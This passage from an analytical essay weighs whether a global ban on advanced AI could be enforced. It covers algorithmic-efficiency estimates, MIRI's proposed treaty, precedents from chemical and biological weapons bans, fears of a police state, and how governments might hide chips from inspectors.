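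Other estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study that found improvements of two- to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) got a median of about tenfold from one method, which it calls quite unreliable. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also guesses tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between two and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measured how quickly developers reduce the computing power needed to match an existing ability, which is the rate that matters most to enforcers. It found 16- to 60-fold a year, depending on the averaging method, and forecasts about 20-fold over the next year.

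The next table applies some of these rates to an ability that takes 10²⁵ operations today. The last column uses 16 H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's treaty would leave unmonitored.

| Yearly reduction | Operations needed after three years | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁵ | 50 years |
| Twofold | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 6 years |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10²³ | 1.8 years |
| Tenfold | 10²² | 18 days |
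| 20-fold | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 2 days |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10¹⁹ | 2 hours |

Regulators have a few years to tighten the rules at the threefold rate, but at the tenfold rate anyone with half a million dollars' worth of chips could soon do in under three weeks what now takes a 10,000-chip data centre a month.

The faster rates may not apply to small computers. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an estimate that AI training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Using experiments on small models and a survey of other work, they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale, or at most about 1.5-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold in the original estimate. Most of the remaining gain came from two changes that help mainly in large training runs. If this is right, a cap on the size of training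 runs would also block much of the benefit of better algorithms, and home computers would stay harmless for longer.

There are reasons to doubt that reassurance. Epoch AI points out that the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, and the researchers extrapolated from them to runs 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI also thinks much of the recent progress comes from better training data, including text written by stronger models. DistilBERT, an early example of a small model that learned from a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's ability with 3% of the computation. If a ban left today's strongest models in use, people breaking it could use those models to train better small ones.

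### Why MIRI would restrict research as well

Regulators could respond to better algorithms by lowering the limits every year, but the limits would eventually cover consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and say that trying to would not be morally desirable. They would restrict research instead, so that the limits don't have to fall so fast.

The benefit of restrictions could be large. If progress continues at threefold a year, in about three and a half years 16 H100s will be able to do in one year what takes 10²⁵ operations today. If restrictions slowed progress to 1.3-fold a year, reaching that point would take about 15 years.

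Sudden advances are another reason for the restrictions. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Inspectors could prepare for steady progress, but they might get no warning of a jump like that. A completely different way to build AI might need so few chips that hardware limits would not stop it.

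Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so officials could interview them regularly. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only methods on a permitted list. A government would struggle to recruit many leading researchers into a secret project without somebody noticing. But interviews will reveal much less if AI systems learn to do the research themselves.

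The loss of liberty would be serious for these researchers, who would have to explain their work to officials and keep some of their ideas to themselves. The United States has tried to suppress dangerous ideas before. In 1979 it got a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. A ban on AI research would face the same problem whenever several people could independently work out the same improvement.

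### Whether states kept earlier bans

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbids countries to develop or stockpile biological weapons, but it created no inspectorate. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and carried on developing such weapons, as AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* points out. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make civilian medicines and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Moscow blamed the deaths on bad meat. Western governments got good evidence of the whole programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain.

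The history of Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons program, suggests that whistleblowers would be slow to expose a secret AI project. If Biopreparat had 20,000 staff on average, it operated for about 300,000 person-years before a defector exposed it. At that rate, a project with 1,000 staff would stay secret for about 300 years. The calculation is crude, because many of the staff probably didn't know what they were working on. People in a democracy can take secrets to newspapers and courts, so relying on whistleblowers would restrain democracies more than dictatorships.

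The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 does have inspectors, and its record is much better. By 2023 they had confirmed that every declared stockpile was destroyed, more than 72,000 tonnes, including the American and Russian ones. They did less well with weapons that members hid. Syria joined in 2013 and surrendered about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but investigators appointed by the United Nations found that its forces used sarin, a nerve agent, in 2017. The convention lets members demand an inspection anywhere at short notice, but none did so in its first 25 years.

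Whether a similar record would be good enough for AI depends on the reason for the ban. If the aim is to preserve people's jobs and bargaining power, a treaty that most countries obeyed would achieve most of what its supporters want, because a few small violations would do limited harm. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, one successful violation could kill everyone.

Countries would also be more tempted to cheat on an AI ban than on the bans on chemical and biological weapons. Those weapons are hard to use in battle, and the most powerful countries could give them up and still have nuclear weapons. Advanced AI could bring wealth as well as military strength, so a secret project would appeal to any leaders who thought they could control the result.

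Mistaken suspicion is dangerous too. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq to remove chemical and biological weapons that UN inspectors had not found, and Iraq turned out to have no stockpiles. A country with no secret data centre could have similar trouble proving that it had none.

### Technologies that states left alone

States have often held back from technologies that looked useful, sometimes without a treaty. Between 31 and 38 countries have considered or started a nuclear weapons programme, and most gave up. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned weapons designed to scatter radioactive dust, even though an attempt to ban them had failed. Edward Teller, who helped invent the hydrogen bomb, proposed one about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and nobody built it. In the early 1990s the Pentagon ended its Strategic Computing Initiative,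 a ten-year programme to build thinking machines, and moved the money to more practical uses of computers.

People tend to remember the weapons that governments built and forget the ones they didn't, so they probably underestimate how often restraint happens. Fear was one reason for it, but governments also dropped projects because they cost too much, duplicated an existing weapon, or had backers who lost a bureaucratic fight. A government can also drop a technology more easily if the work has one sponsor, is years from producing results and yields nothing to sell along the way. AI has many sponsors and makes money at every stage. Public dislike has helped in other cases, and polls on slowing AI show it here too. Past restraint is good evidence against the claim that AI development is inevitable, but much weaker evidence that a ban on AI would last.

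### Whether a lasting ban needs a police state

Some opponents of a ban fear those who would enforce it more than those who would break it. Belrose thinks a global government strong enough to enforce an indefinite ban would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. Matthew Barnett expects an indefinite pause to fail eventually unless there is a worldwide police state. He would accept such a state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he doesn't think the evidence shows that it is.

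If advanced AI were banned, research might move to countries with weaker rules, so the ban would need worldwide enforcement. Algorithms might also improve until a personal computer is enough to build general AI, and then governments would have to monitor personal computers or give up on the ban. Whoever ran the enforcement system could use it to stay in power, and that danger is greater now because many democracies are already weakening. Some people would consider a permanent tyranny worse than extinction.

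Controlling AI chips would require more monitoring of ordinary work than controlling uranium does. Supporters of a ban often compare the two because governments already control uranium without spying on everyone. In large quantities, uranium that can fuel a reactor has only two main uses, making bombs and making electricity, so inspectors can guard the power station and ignore what people do with the electricity. AI chips do the ordinary work themselves, such as reading heart scans, forecasting the weather or drafting letters. To be sure that a customer is not training a forbidden model, an inspector has to learn something about what the customer is doing. Officials who controlled the chips could also deny them to a newspaper or an opposition party.

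How much inspectors would have to learn depends partly on engineering. Sensors that measure a chip's power use and network traffic might distinguish training from ordinary use. Inspectors might also rerun parts of a declared training run to check that the developer had described it honestly. With these methods, a hospital could prove that it was training a small model without showing anyone its patients' scans. But Peter Barnett writes that the methods still have to advance beyond prototypes and withstand attacks by governments. Until then, inspectors who needed certainty would have to see the work itself or have the chips switched off.

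On their book's website, If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that governments already ban chemical weapons without becoming totalitarian, and that one more prohibition would barely add to their power. They think a ban would not be invasive today because a frontier model needs so many specialised chips and so much electricity. They accept that developers might be able to do meaningful work on a laptop in ten years if chips and algorithms keep improving. They therefore agree with Matthew Barnett that a ban could become oppressive if the technology kept advancing, but disagree with him about whether governments could stop those advances.

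Scher and colleagues think the present course threatens liberty more than their proposed treaty would, because if a private company built a superintelligence and kept it under control, perhaps one to ten people would hold unrivalled power. The treaty would give officials only narrow authority, share control between countries and make the system transparent. This is a strong reply to people who expect controllable superintelligence soon. It will not persuade Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, because they would have to accept new police powers to prevent something they don't expect.

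In an interview with Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, David Krueger, an AI researcher who helped set up the British government's AI Safety Institute, proposed getting rid of the giant data centres, the latest AI chips and the means of making them, while leaving consumer electronics alone. He prefers this to letting a government watch everything people do on their computers, which he thinks would be dangerous and likely to fail. Mattila objects that even a hardware ban would give governments extraordinary authority over information and private business.

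Krueger's plan would protect privacy better than MIRI's treaty but take away more of the technology people use. The office worker could keep her laptop private, but she would lose any chatbot that ran in an AI data centre. The clinic that helps the farmer might have to rely on a model that could run on an ordinary computer. The plan would also give other countries more time to respond to cheating. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild its AI infrastructure if governments dismantled the chips and the factories, whereas a country that kept its chips might break the rules quickly.

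AI Impacts disputes that stopping AI would require such drastic measures. American regulators made nuclear power so expensive that no reactor started after 1978 was completed until 2023. Their rules applied only in the United States, but countries that build reactors today still use types designed before 1970. The rest of the American economy kept growing, and the United States did not become a police state. Innovation usually depends on a few cities with the right people and investors, and a cluster crushed by regulation typically doesn't just move abroad. AI Impacts expects algorithmic progress to slow sharply during a long pause because money and talent would go elsewhere.

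AI Impacts is replying partly to the blogger Scott Alexander, who thinks a world without advanced AI has a better than even chance of ending up "dead or careening towards Venezuela" within a century. AI Impacts considers that far too pessimistic and expects society to get by, with slower but real progress.

AI spreads more easily than nuclear power, which makes nuclear power a weaker precedent for a ban. AI Impacts accepts that people can do AI research remotely and send the result anywhere as software. Most of its historical examples of restraint also lasted only about 50 years. That is nearly long enough for people alive now, since a 50-year ban would cover most of the office worker's remaining life, and the heart patient would not live to see it end. But AI Impacts argues that force would not be enough to preserve a ban for 1,000 years, because each generation would have to persuade the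 next that it was worth keeping.

### How a full ban could become state-only use

In the worked example with invented numbers, a full ban was better than open development as long as the chance of it turning into state-only use was below about 64%. We have no evidence for the true chance, but we can describe how a government would cheat and which inspections would catch it.

A government that expected a ban could buy chips in advance and leave them out of its declaration. With 10,000 H100s, it could take about nine months to train a model with as much computation as the office worker's chatbot used in training, while everyone else kept to the treaty's much lower limit. It might not get anywhere near superintelligence, but it could have much stronger AI than its citizens while officially supporting a full ban. If inspectors tracked all new chips, the government couldn't secretly replace its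 hidden ones as they wore out, though better algorithms could make up for some of the loss.

Military sites would be the natural place to hide violations, since they are already secret. Peter Barnett thinks governments may refuse to let inspectors into them, but he points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Inspectors could count missiles without learning the plans for using them, but checking what a military computer is doing without seeing secrets is harder. As a last resort, a ministry could disconnect its chips and let inspectors from a rival country confirm that the chips had no power. This would reveal very little, but the ministry could no longer use those chips for permitted work.

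The inspections would have to cover the armed forces' chips from the factory onwards. Rivals' inspectors would need continuous access to declared military data centres, and the right to visit other sites at short notice when power use, cooling equipment or intelligence gave grounds for suspicion. With these measures, inspectors would probably find a project with 100,000 chips and might well find one with 10,000. They could easily miss 1,000 chips in an ordinary building, and would almost certainly miss a copied model running on a handful of chips.

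How long a violation takes matters as much as its size. If inspectors have a 30% chance of finding a hidden site in any year, they have an 83% chance of finding it within five years but only a 3% chance within a month. They could catch a project that took years, but one that took a few weeks would usually be over before they arrived. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, many projects that now take years would soon take weeks. So a ban that begins early and slows research has a fair chance of keeping governments from running at least the largest projects, but one that begins late and allows research to continue would probably bind only the public.

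Detecting a violation by a great power would not necessarily stop it. If the United States or China broke the ban, the other's strongest threat would be to restart its own AI programme. That threat would deter violations if both governments feared losing control of AI. If they feared only each other, the treaty could collapse into an AI race.

The two governments could also cheat together. American and Chinese inspectors would have good reason to expose each other's secret projects, but no reason to object if both governments decided to exempt their armed forces. Scher and colleagues limit how many parties must consent to changes in their agreement, so that it can adapt quickly. This could also let the two powers legally replace a full ban with state-only use, even if every inspector did the job properly. The office worker could vote against an American government that agreed to this, if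 she found out. The farmer would depend on inspectors from other countries who had a right to enter the same sites and publish what they found.
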